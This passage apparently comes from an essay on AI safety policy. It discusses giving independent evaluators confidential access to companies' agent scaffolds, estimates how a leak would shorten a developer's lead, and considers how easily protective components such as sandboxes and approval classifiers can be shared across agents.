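Confidential access addresses the measurement problem because an evaluator can run the company's best scaffold without revealing it to rivals. The EU code already requires something similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or no evaluator can be found. The evaluators get extensive access and must follow strict confidentiality rules.

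Giving evaluators access to a secret scaffold raises the risk of a leak, but it need not shorten the developer's lead by much. Suppose that, on average, rivals would take six months to rediscover the secret and a leak through evaluators would take two years. The average lead would then fall from 6 months to 4.8 (1/(1/6 + 1/24)). If the developer published the scaffold instead, its lead would last only as long as a rival needs to build its own version.

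A company that published details of its product features after a delay would give rivals little help, since the first rival usually has a working version after about three months anyway. The right delay is harder to choose for an internal research scaffold. Publishing after six months could end a lead over rivals, while waiting two years might leave researchers studying software that the company no longer uses.

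Sharing only the protective parts works best when they are easy to separate from the rest. Claude Code is closed, but Anthropic's sandbox is a reusable package that Pi's users can install as an extension. An approval classifier is harder to share because it depends on a particular model and prompt. Even sandboxes don't separate perfectly. Omnigent supplies a sandbox for Claude Code but relies on the one built into Codex, and Barbaste and colleagues take this as evidence that it is hard to make one sandbox fit every agent.
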